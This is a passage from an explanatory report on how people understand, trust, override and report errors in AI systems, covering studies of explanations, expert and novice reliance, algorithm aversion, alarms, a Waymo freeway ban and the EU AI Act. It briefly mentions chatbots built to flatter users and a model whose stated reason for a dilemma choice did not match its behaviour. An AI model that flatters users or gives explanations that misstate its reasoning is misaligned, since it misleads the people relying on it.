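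Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested readable models in four experiments with a total of 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and participants either saw its formula or were given it as a black box. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and all versions of the model gave the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

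In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, even though following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. People who saw the eight-feature formula guessed the predictions worst, so showing how a model works did not help when there was too much to take in.

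The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and ignored how few bedrooms there were, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who had seen the model's formula corrected this error less than people who had seen the model as a black box. The result held in a second experiment, which scaled the prices down to typical American levels.

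A participant with the formula could have worked out that three bathrooms would produce a high price, but knowing what a model will predict is different from noticing that the prediction is wrong. Participants seem to have overlooked how unusual the apartment was because the formula took up their attention. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with a formula corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note on the screen pointed out unusual apartments, and the difference between the formula and the black box almost disappeared. The harm therefore came from how the information was presented, which a designer can change. The evidence on mistakes rests on very few apartments, and the one with three bathrooms was invented.

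Explanations written by language models have a different weakness. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. All of them saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the predictions, and the others also saw explanations that were neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

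Marusich and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to people's accuracy, although people followed the AI system significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. In a follow-up analysis, explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, which may be why the extra reliance did not improve accuracy. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, persuasive explanations did not make people less accurate, but people took longer to decide after the extremely persuasive ones.

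Explanations help people catch errors only if those for wrong outputs look different from those for right ones. A language model can write a fluent justification for either. If the doctor reads that a short stay and stable blood pressure support the forecast, she has a reason to accept it even if it is wrong.

Explanations can also fail to help when the AI is not a language model. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis which found that explanations based on features or rules often help no more than the prediction alone. They add that the effect may depend on the task, since explanations did improve decisions in an experiment on mushroom picking.

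### Whether explanations help people predict other answers

An explanation that fails to expose a mistake might still teach people how the system behaves. Researchers test whether it does by showing someone a model's answer to one question and asking them to predict its answer to a related one, first without the model's explanation and then with it.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave this test to 28 people, using yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had answered. When given explanations, people became much more confident in their predictions, from an average of 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but hardly more accurate, from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 questions in each phase, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The explanations always came in the second phase, so practice may account for some of the rise in confidence.

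Explanations helped most when they included a rule that also applied to the new question, but a striking, irrelevant detail could mislead participants. For example, one participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police officers' work dangerous.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable conclusion from a much larger test. They had 18 language models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, then asked other language models to predict their answers for patients who differed in one or two respects. They measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations achieved:

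gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The gain is the rise in accuracy divided by the original error rate, so a rise from 80% to 85% is a gain of 0.05/0.20, or 25%. The explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%, depending on the model. A model's own explanations were more useful than those written by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that other models lack. By the same formula, the people in Hong and Roth's study gained about 5%, though on a different task.

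Mayne and colleagues also found that between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor got the new answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, explaining that it should not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

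The predictors in this test were language models, so the gains may not carry over to people. Hong and Roth also tested two language models, on a larger set of questions than they gave people. Explanations raised the stronger model's accuracy by about 15 percentage points and the weaker one's by about 30, compared with two points for people. On the questions that people also answered, a language model made the same prediction as a person only about 60% of the time, while chance would give about 50%.

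Language models can also pass such tests without using the explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), language models had to predict how another model would classify short texts. Given only the category names, they were right more than 70% of the time on several sets of texts, because they could classify the texts themselves. In a task about dentists, physicians and surgeons, their predictions were equally accurate whether the explanation linked dentists to "teeth" and "dentistry" or used academic words such as "professor".

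Hiding the category names created a new problem, because the best-scoring explanations then revealed only which name belonged to each hidden category, not how the model worked. Mayne and colleagues avoid part of this problem by subtracting how well their predictors could do without the explanation.

Looking inside a model does not necessarily help either. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested three tools that translate a language model's internal activity into readable descriptions. An AI agent had to predict whether a particular change to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour, and it was no more accurate with any of the tools than when it read only the conversation. The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that changed and the behaviour, but predicting the effect of a change requires knowing whether one causes the other. The tool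 that wrote free-form descriptions stated this causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where it existed.

### The teammate that explained less

Explanations may not even increase trust. Hauptman and colleagues had 44 people set up a simulated computer network with a teammate they believed was an AI, though a researcher was typing its messages from a script. Each participant moved the cables while the teammate configured the devices. In one round, the teammate showed its commands and explained why it was using them. In the other, it only announced when it started and finished a task.

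Participants trusted the teammate less when it explained itself (an average of 1.77 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.96 when it did not) and rated it as less competent. The explanations did not significantly change how well participants thought they understood its actions. Hauptman and colleagues suggest that the messages distracted people from their own work and that such a simple task needed little explanation; only 14% of participants asked for more.

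On this scale, 1 means strong disagreement that the teammate was trustworthy, so participants apparently distrusted both versions of the teammate, which is odd because it did its job. If the survey had recorded the answers in reverse order, the finding would reverse too. The study is therefore weak evidence that explanations reduce trust, but it does suggest that explaining more does not automatically increase trust.

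### The case for explanations on other grounds

Explanations have purposes besides helping a user decide on the next case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that a regulator asking why someone was refused a loan may need a different kind of explanation from an engineer looking for a fault or a manager making a decision.

One purpose of explanation is accountability. When twelve of Hauptman and colleagues' participants later discussed what they would want from an AI teammate, they asked for more written explanation as it acted more independently, so that they could reconstruct what had happened if something went wrong. They expected the human team leader to answer for the AI's mistakes. Such a record can be useful even if nobody reads it during the work.

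Explanations also help people contest decisions. The European Union's data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions made by algorithms. Suppose a hospital leaves a patient out of its support programme because of a forecast that he will not be readmitted. If he learns that the forecast was based on his having no history of heart failure, he can point out that his record is wrong. He does not need to predict the system's other forecasts to do this. But the explanation has to be true, since a false but convincing one could persuade him to drop a valid complaint.

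The best evidence in these studies is about debugging. In the pneumonia project, the most accurate models were neural networks, which had presumably also learned that asthma lowered the risk. The researchers knew several ways to correct that error, but they decided against using the networks on patients because they could not see what else might need correcting. For example, if pregnant women also received especially intensive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy made pneumonia less dangerous.

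With a readable model, an expert can delete the asthma term or redraw its curve. Caruana and colleagues also found that their model scored chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering the risk, perhaps for the same reason, and that the original project had missed both patterns. However, an expert can recognize only the faults that conflict with what she knows, so a false pattern that matched medical opinion would seem to confirm that the model was sound.

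Added explanations can also help engineers find faults, provided somebody tests them. Karvonen and colleagues describe how the language model Gemma misread a short piece of code. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", but its output could exceed "max". With inputs of 10 and 2, it returned numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. An investigating agent proposed that the names were misleading Gemma and changed them to "a" and "b". The error then occurred in only one of 30 attempts.

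People had different tasks in the pneumonia project and the apartment experiments, which may explain why the results seem to conflict on whether a readable model exposes mistakes. The medical researchers examined the model before anyone relied on it and could take as long as they needed over each part. The participants pricing apartments had to judge one case after another with the formula in front of them. If experts find and remove a fault before a hospital adopts the system, patients can benefit even if the explanations never help the doctor at the bedside. Caruana and colleagues did not measure whether patients fared better with the repaired model, so this benefit is plausible but unproven.

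## Trust and overriding when a system surprises people

Even a system that experts have checked and repaired will sometimes surprise its users. Suppose the readmission tool forecasts that a patient who seems fully recovered will be back in the hospital within a month. Either the tool is wrong or the doctor has missed something, and the doctor has to decide which is more likely before using the forecast. That decision may also affect how much the doctor trusts the tool's later forecasts.

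### Four cases

A forecast can be expected or surprising, and it can be right or wrong.

| Forecast | What the doctor tends to do | Mistake that can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Expected and right | Accepts it | None |
| Expected and wrong | Accepts it without checking | She accepts a bad forecast |
| Surprising and right | Doubts it and may override it | She overrides a good forecast |
| Surprising and wrong | Doubts it and may override it | She accepts a bad forecast if she defers to the tool |

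A wrong forecast is hard to catch when the doctor expected the system to make it, because nothing prompts her to look again. The exception is a mistake she has learned to recognize, such as the system predicting readmission for a heart-failure patient who has recovered well.

Overriding every surprising forecast would be a poor policy. For yes-or-no forecasts, it helps only if more than half of the surprising ones are wrong, because each override either corrects a wrong forecast or turns a right one into a mistake.

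Few experiments measure what people expected a system to do. Most ask participants for their own judgement first, then show them AI advice that agrees or disagrees with it. Disagreement is a reasonable substitute for surprise, but a doctor who knows that a tool exaggerates risk will often expect it to disagree with her.

### When the advice contradicts a first judgement

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, gave 81 people eight short descriptions of patients' symptoms. For each, participants chose among three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, heard a recorded AI recommendation and chose again. The researchers scripted the recommendations to confirm half of each participant's first choices and contradict the other half, regardless of which diagnosis was correct.

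Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI disagreed with them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Their confidence rose by 0.96 points after agreement and fell by only 0.09 after disagreement. They took an average of 6.0 seconds to make their final choice after disagreement and 2.7 after agreement, so agreement seems to have prompted little further thought.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the uneven change in confidence as confirmation bias. They argue that an unbiased person would lose about as much confidence from disagreement as she would gain from agreement. But this does not follow if she can switch to the AI's diagnosis. Suppose she gives her first choice a 50% chance and the other two diagnoses 25% each, and she believes that the AI is right 70% of the time, with its errors split evenly between the two wrong answers. By Bayes' rule, agreement should raise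 her confidence to 82%. Disagreement should make her switch to the AI's diagnosis with 61% confidence, also above her initial 50%. In the experiment, people who switched did become slightly more confident (by 0.24 points), while those who kept their diagnosis became less confident (by 0.36). Bias may still have played a part, but these average changes are not enough to establish it.

Agreement is harmful when the person and the system make the same mistake. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI help. When the AI's figure matched a pathologist's own mistaken estimate, it reinforced the mistake. The researchers call this false confirmation.

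Experts often make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde et al., 2025), 223 dermatologists classified 24 sets of skin images as benign or malignant, before and after seeing AI advice. In the 1,384 cases where the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, the dermatologist switched to the right answer only 139 times (10%). In the 569 cases where the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist gave up the right answer 82 times (14%).

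The dermatologists gained a net 57 correct answers out of about 5,350, which matches the one-point rise in accuracy that the study reports. If they had switched whenever the AI disagreed, they would have gained 1,384 correct answers and lost 569, raising accuracy by about 15 points. They missed most of that improvement by overriding the AI, but they had no way of knowing that always switching would help, because the researchers controlled how often the AI was right.

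Novices can be much more willing to switch to an AI's answer. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants with no experience of AI who read its written explanations switched to its answer in 76.7% of cases where it was right and they had been wrong, and in 73.3% of cases where it was wrong. The dermatologists mostly overrode the AI and the novices mostly followed it, but neither group was good at telling when it was right. The tasks were too different to compare the groups directly, but *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of studies of AI advice, also reports that experts are less likely to follow incorrect advice.

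*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that people gave AI recommendations too little weight compared with their own first opinions, as they do with advice from other people. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who thought they were better than an AI model at spotting deception tended to depart further from its predictions.

People sometimes welcome disagreement. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read three AI advisors' replies to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. One advisor appealed to the value the participant ranked higher but recommended the option that this value seemed to count against. Participants chose this advisor 40% of the time when asked whom they would consult, more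 often than the advisor that appealed to the same value and recommended the decision it favoured. This preference weakened when participants considered using the advisors for new tasks. Participants rejected all three advisors 12% of the time when choosing one to consult, but 38% of the time when choosing one to act for them. An unexpected view may be useful to someone who remains free to ignore it. However, Park and colleagues inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the advice that was meant to oppose their view.

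### From surprise to override

Before the doctor overrides a forecast, she has to notice that it differs from what she expected. She then looks for a reason, which may be that the tool malfunctioned, that it misinterpreted the task, or that she missed something. The stranger the forecast looks, the more plausible a malfunction becomes. Robot planners represent this possibility with the random-behaviour hypothesis *M*₀. If she blames the tool, she trusts it less, and if her trust falls far enough, she overrides this forecast and perhaps later ones.

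This sequence can fail at any step. In the case Lee and See describe, the crew of the *Royal Majesty* apparently never reached the first step. A heavy workload makes a mismatch easier to miss. It also makes the reason harder to find because, as the National Academies point out, people generally cannot absorb long explanations when they are very busy.

Time pressure may make people accept wrong answers they would otherwise have questioned, but it does not seem to worsen every kind of overreliance. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had 25 seconds to decide disagreed with incorrect AI predictions more often than people who had 10 seconds. In the pathology study, however, time pressure weakened false confirmation.

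Deference affects how a person explains the surprise. A junior doctor who assumes the tool is more reliable than her own judgment may conclude that she has misjudged the patient and accept the forecast, even though she noticed the mismatch and had time to think about it.

People can also trust an AI system's recommendations to some degree without changing their decisions. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* describes two clinicians who changed none of their treatment decisions after seeing an AI system's recommendations, although both reported some trust in every recommendation. Trust ratings alone would not have shown that the system had no influence on these clinicians' decisions.

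### How much trust an error costs

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that people abandon a system after seeing it make mistakes. In three of its five studies, participants used details from business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model did the same tasks with the same information.

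In four of the studies, one group of participants first saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a second made their own forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. (In one study, the human forecasts came from another participant.) Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or the human's would determine their bonus. The remaining study showed everyone both kinds of forecast, to test whether different payment rules changed the choice.

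The model forecast better than people in every study. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90–97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. Of those who saw both human and model forecasts, 83% saw the model do better, and even they were less likely to choose it than people who had not seen it perform. This last difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that tested it.

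People reacted less to human mistakes than to the model's. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's forecasts. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 among people who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen how their own forecasts turned out, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

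Participants' loss of confidence in the model may have been reasonable. They had been told that thoughtful analysts had built a sophisticated model, and then saw that its forecasts of a student's percentile were off by about 23 points on average. Their mistake was overlooking that their own forecasts were off by about 27 points.

Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that the design was limited because participants chose between the model and the human only once, and did not learn how their choice turned out before the study ended. They could not use the model for some cases and override it for others, as the doctor can. In later experiments that allowed this, people did not show a general aversion to algorithms. In one, they relied on the AI according to its accuracy, its stated confidence and their own confidence, and did nearly as well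 as they could have. Algorithm aversion therefore seems to be a greater risk when people have to accept or reject a whole system than when they can judge each output.

Trust also depends on whether a system fails on easy or hard tasks. In two experiments, people searched for targets with an automated aid that sometimes failed. In the first, it missed targets on either the easy trials or the hard ones. In the second, it failed on either the hard trials alone or both kinds, and its errors were either misses or false alarms. People who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on hard ones, and did worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

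Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar reaction to AI systems that failed on easy questions. The tasks that are hard for an automated aid may differ from those that are hard for people, so a mistake that looks foolish may be weak evidence of how well the aid handles the cases where people most need help.

One failure can also outweigh many successes. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave participants an aid for finding and managing faults in a system they were supervising, and varied how long participants used the aid before it failed. Failures affected participants' trust in the aid, and how carefully they checked it, more than correct recommendations did.

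#### How disagreement can cost trust

A system can lose trust by contradicting people even when it is right. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, model a person who keeps her own answer whenever her confidence is above some threshold. When she is less sure, she follows the AI with probability

*r* = 1 − *d*,

where *d* is the share of her confident cases in which the AI disagrees with her.

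Suppose the AI contradicts her in 20% of the cases where she is confident. She then follows it in 80% of the cases where she is unsure. If the AI would get 90% of the unsure cases right and she would get 60%, her accuracy on them is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%. If the AI had never contradicted her when she was confident, her accuracy would have been 90%. In this model, disagreement makes her follow the AI less often by the same amount whether she or the AI was right. Amin and colleagues base this assumption on earlier findings that disagreement in confident cases has a disproportionate effect on trust. The person in the model also never learns from the results which of them was right.

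#### People need to find out about errors

An error lowers trust only if people find out about it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. In the first four discussions, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth discussion tested how much participants still relied on it.

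When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, the chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21%. Without this feedback, the always-right chatbot persuaded participants 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%. Reliance generally started high and fell when people saw evidence of mistakes.

Steyvers and Kumar cite studies in which people did learn how accurate an AI system was without feedback, by comparing its answers with ones they were sure of. This may have been difficult in the study by Jones and colleagues, who chose questions that people often got wrong. Students in a trial run averaged only 47% on these two-choice questions. A chatbot that was always right would therefore have contradicted many answers that participants felt sure of, which could have made it seem no better than one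 that was always wrong.

A hospital doctor also can't easily tell whether a forecast was right for a patient she enrols in the support programme, because the programme may have kept the patient well.

### Surprises in cockpits, hospitals and cars

In a cockpit, surprises often come from automation that is working as designed. An autopilot has several modes, and the same instruction can have different effects in each. On some airliners, a single knob sets the angle of descent in one mode and the rate of descent in another. A crew that has lost track of the mode, an error called mode confusion, can enter a sensible number and get a dangerous descent. The pilots may suspect a malfunction, and they are right to take over if the descent is dangerous. But unless they learn that the mode caused it, their mental model will still be wrong and the same thing can happen again.

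Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, argued that such troubles arise because automated equipment, though it performs well in normal conditions, gives people too little feedback. He thought people were wrong to blame too much automation. This fits Woods and Sarter's finding that crews often noticed their misunderstandings late. A pilot who can see that the aircraft is about to descend steeply can correct it with much less urgency.

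Doctors often override software even when it does not surprise them. Prescribing programs warn about drug interactions, allergies and unusual doses. Most of these warnings are unsurprising, and doctors dismiss many of them. A doctor who has repeatedly seen the same warning for patients it did not matter to comes to expect both the warning and its irrelevance, and may dismiss it without reading it, even when it is right. Removing warnings that rarely matter would be a better fix than making the system behave as doctors expect, which would not help because they already expect it to be wrong.

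Driver-assistance systems give people little time to decide whether to override them. A car that brakes hard on an apparently empty road may have detected a pedestrian behind a parked van or mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, and the driver cannot tell which before the car slows down. If she presses the accelerator, she may override a correct response, but if she does nothing and the car was wrong, the driver behind may hit her.

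After the car brakes, the driver has more time to decide what to do. If the braking seemed pointless, she may switch the system off for future journeys and lose its help in real emergencies. Her choice resembles the one in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, because she is accepting or rejecting the whole system. Knowing why the car braked might help her decide, but many drivers never find out.

### When a public authority overrides a system

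Waymo's cars have no human driver, so nobody inside supervises the driving as a person using driver assistance would. In November 2026, a public authority intervened instead, after the cars had repeatedly entered freeway construction zones.

The US road safety regulator's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes one incident on April 11 and five on April 19 in which Waymo cars in Phoenix did not recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides in May to work on the problem and began resuming them on July 29, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

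On November 11, after further failures, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and that a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. In the separate incident, a car had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The department called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety and said the restriction would last until Waymo showed that it had corrected the problem. Waymo said that nobody had been hurt and no collisions had occurred. It then paused freeway rides in its other US markets.

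By contrast, Waymo's own analyses of its overall safety record have found that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

The safety record and the ban are compatible. An average over many millions of miles is weak evidence of how the cars handle a rare situation, such as a closed lane with people working in it. Most of those miles were also probably on city streets, since Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public only the previous November and paused them in May. Road workers also rely on drivers to stay out of a closure, and a car that enters one endangers them even if it hits nobody.

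The ban could still make travel less safe overall. Some passengers will take a longer route on city streets, and others will travel by freeway with a human driver. If Waymo's cars are also much safer than human drivers on freeways, the second group will face more risk than before. Waymo's overall record is not specific to freeways, so it does not show whether its cars are much safer there.

The department's order covers all freeway driving, although the construction incidents occurred in far fewer places. A narrower ban might not have worked, because a car that fails to recognize a closure cannot be relied on to avoid it. Waymo could still operate on city streets. The department could limit the ban to freeways because many of the errors followed a pattern that people could describe.

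### What the law requires of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act deals directly with understanding and overriding. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many of those used in hiring, lending and education, and some medical devices. Their developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

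- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar control.

Under Article 26, organizations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters for deference because a junior employee who fears punishment for overriding a system has little real power to do so.

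The Act, as passed in 2024, was to apply these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Article 14 does not require a system to do what its overseer expects, or the overseer to be able to predict each output. It also doesn't set a standard for how often overrides should be right. It mentions the danger of relying on a system too much, but not the danger of rejecting good advice. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study were free to reject the AI's advice, and they lost far more correct answers by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice.

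Better information can help people override a system more accurately. The National Academies describe an experiment in which people had to accept or reject an AI agent's recommendations. When they could see the agent's reasoning too, they correctly accepted its recommendations 11% more often and correctly rejected them 12% more often. Also showing them its uncertainty increased correct acceptances by another 2% and correct rejections by another 14%. This supports the Act's requirement that people be able to understand a system as well as override it.

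## How people notice and report errors

A doctor who overrides a wrong forecast helps one patient. If she also reports it, the developer may be able to correct the fault for everyone else. To do either, she first has to notice the error, usually before anyone knows the right answer.

Until the outcome is known, people can compare a forecast only with what they expected, so surprise is their main sign that something may be wrong. Most of the ChatGPT users interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they could generally tell when an answer was wrong, especially on subjects they knew. One relied on the feeling that an answer was "a weird way to say it".

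Surprise is quick and effortless, but a correct output can surprise people as much as a wrong one. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of chatbots that flatter their users, one participant had a mistaken theory about why a machine-learning model was performing badly. A chatbot designed to flatter less contradicted the theory, and the participant later rated that chatbot as unreliable.

### How often a surprise is an error

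How much a surprise tells the doctor depends on how many of her surprises turn out to be errors. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that surprise her, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that surprise her. Surprising errors then make up *eh* of all outputs, and surprising correct outputs make up (1 − *e*)*f*. The share of surprises that are errors is

*eh* / (*eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*).

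Consider two invented systems that each make 1,000 decisions:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 92% |
| Errors | 50 | 80 |
| Errors that surprise | 40 (80%) | 72 (90%) |
| Correct outputs | 950 | 920 |
| Correct outputs that surprise | 190 (20%) | 23 (2.5%) |
| All surprises | 230 | 95 |
| Share of surprises that are errors | **17%** | **76%** |

Someone who checks every surprising output finds an error in about one in six checks with system A and about three in four with system B.

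Most of this difference arises because A's correct outputs surprise people more often than B's do. If they surprised people as rarely as B's, 63% of A's surprising outputs would be errors. Changing only how often A's errors surprise people, to match B's, would raise the figure from 17% to just 19%.

Surprise is a better sign of error with B partly because B makes more errors. With A's error rate, 65% of B's surprises would be errors instead of 76%. Surprise can therefore be a poor guide to errors in a very accurate system, even one that seldom does anything odd. If a system were 99.5% accurate but otherwise like B, 45 errors and 249 correct outputs would surprise people in 10,000 decisions, so only 15% of surprises would be errors.

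In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured something close to *h* and *f*. They showed each of 800 people one AI judgement about a moral situation, along with the AI's reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. The researchers had inserted errors into some of it. People flagged 69% of the reasoning with contradictions, 66% with invented details and 39% with missing steps, but also 15.5% of the sound reasoning. If 5% of the reasoning people met contained a contradiction and the rest was sound, 19% of their flags would be correct. If the errors were missing steps instead, 12% would be correct. Both figures are much closer to A than to B.

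Flagging an error when asked differs from being surprised by it, and people may look harder when a question suggests that something could be wrong. Moral judgements are also harder to check than most forecasts. But the result for missing steps probably applies more widely, because readers see nothing odd when a step is left out. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the unaltered reasoning of six AI models.

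People flagged fewer errors when they agreed with the AI's verdict. They also flagged fewer when its reasoning sounded confident, reporting errors in 40.5% of all the reasoning in a confident tone, compared with 47% in a neutral one.

### What false alarms do to later alarms

Research on alarms shows how people respond when a warning sign is often wrong. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) uses the formula above with an alarm in place of a surprise. In the first experiment, 56 students did mental arithmetic in a simulated chemical plant while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. The system caught 80% of the faulty containers but also went off for 40% of the sound ones. The researchers varied the share of faulty containers between groups, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of a group's alarms were true.

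In the second half of the experiment, students responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and to almost all of them when 70% or 90% were true. Of the 35 students in the groups where half the alarms or fewer were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms. This was a sensible way to score points, since a wrong response lost as many points as a right one earned and nobody could check whether an alarm was true. In a hospital, ignoring a true alarm may do far more harm than responding to a false one.

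People who responded to surprise as the students responded to these alarms would dismiss most of A's surprising outputs and follow up on nearly all of B's. But the researchers told the students, after a practice round, what share of the alarms were true. Users of an AI system have to estimate from experience how often a surprising output is an error, and they may never learn which of those outputs were errors.

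When students in a second experiment could check an alarm before responding, they ignored far fewer true alarms. This was so even when checking took more effort, though the effect depended on how busy they were with other tasks.

False alarms do much less harm when people can dismiss them quickly. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) studied 78 professional annotators who marked faces in videos so that software could blur them. Some worked with an AI that suggested only likely faces, and others with one that also suggested doubtful ones. The second group had more mistakes to remove, but they finished sooner and missed fewer faces. They could remove a false face from a whole clip with two clicks, whereas adding a missing one meant drawing and adjusting a box by hand. A surprising readmission forecast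 takes longer to check, since the doctor may have to reread the patient's record or examine him again.

### From noticing to reporting

Before people report a possible error, they have to decide that it is an error and that reporting it is worth the effort. They also need somewhere to send the report and, to keep reporting, some sign that their reports help.

#### Deciding that it was an error

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, measured how many people notice a chatbot's errors and how many report them. They asked 180 people to make everyday plans with a chatbot, such as choosing a smart lock or arranging a trip. Two of each person's three plans broke a stated requirement, for example by scheduling a lock's installation in two weeks when the user needed it within one. Participants could accept a plan or ask for changes. At the end, the researchers pointed out each error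 and asked participants whether they had noticed it.

| What participants said afterwards | Faulty plans | Named the error in their request | Accepted the faulty part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the error | 162 | 72% | 24% |
| Suspected a problem | 84 | 1% | 90% |
| Noticed nothing | 114 | 4% | 92% |

People who only suspected a problem behaved almost exactly like people who noticed nothing. Some may have remembered a suspicion only after the researchers revealed the error, which would exaggerate the gap between suspecting and reporting. But these participants had an easy way to object and could still see the requirements on the screen, so people outside an experiment would probably report less.

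People who suspect an error sometimes don't pursue it because they think the system probably knows better. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when a chatbot was wrong, people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to reach the right answer. In Sharma, Zhang and colleagues' *Feedback by Design* (2026), an interview study of 16 chatbot users, one participant sometimes wanted to correct a chatbot but said "I hold back because I'm also learning from its response".

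With system A, this deference is reasonable in any single case, because a user who assumes that the system is right whenever it surprises her will be correct 83% of the time. But if every user reasons this way, nobody reports any of the 40 surprising errors. One remedy would be to let people report a doubt without claiming that the system was wrong. The developer, who may later learn the right answers, could then separate the 40 errors from the 190 false alarms.

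#### Whether a report is worth the effort

Suppose a report takes five minutes and helps only if it is valid. A user of system B should then send one whenever a valid report is worth more than about seven minutes of her time. For a user of system A, the threshold is 29 minutes, because so few of her reports would be valid.

Many users work around an error instead of reporting it. The people Sharma and colleagues interviewed often repeated or reworded their request, started a new conversation, switched to another chatbot or did the work themselves. Some were sure something was wrong but found it hard to explain what. The study cites an analysis of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, of which only 3.89% contained any feedback. This shows how little developers hear from users, though it does not measure how often users report errors, because many of the conversations may have had nothing to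 report.

#### Having a channel and getting an answer

Some people don't know that they can report a problem. The five less experienced users in the interviews often gave up when a conversation went wrong, and one said of giving feedback, "I didn't know it was possible". In other cases, people have no way to report a problem. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that a developer can design a diagnostic assistant to receive no feedback from doctors once it is in use.

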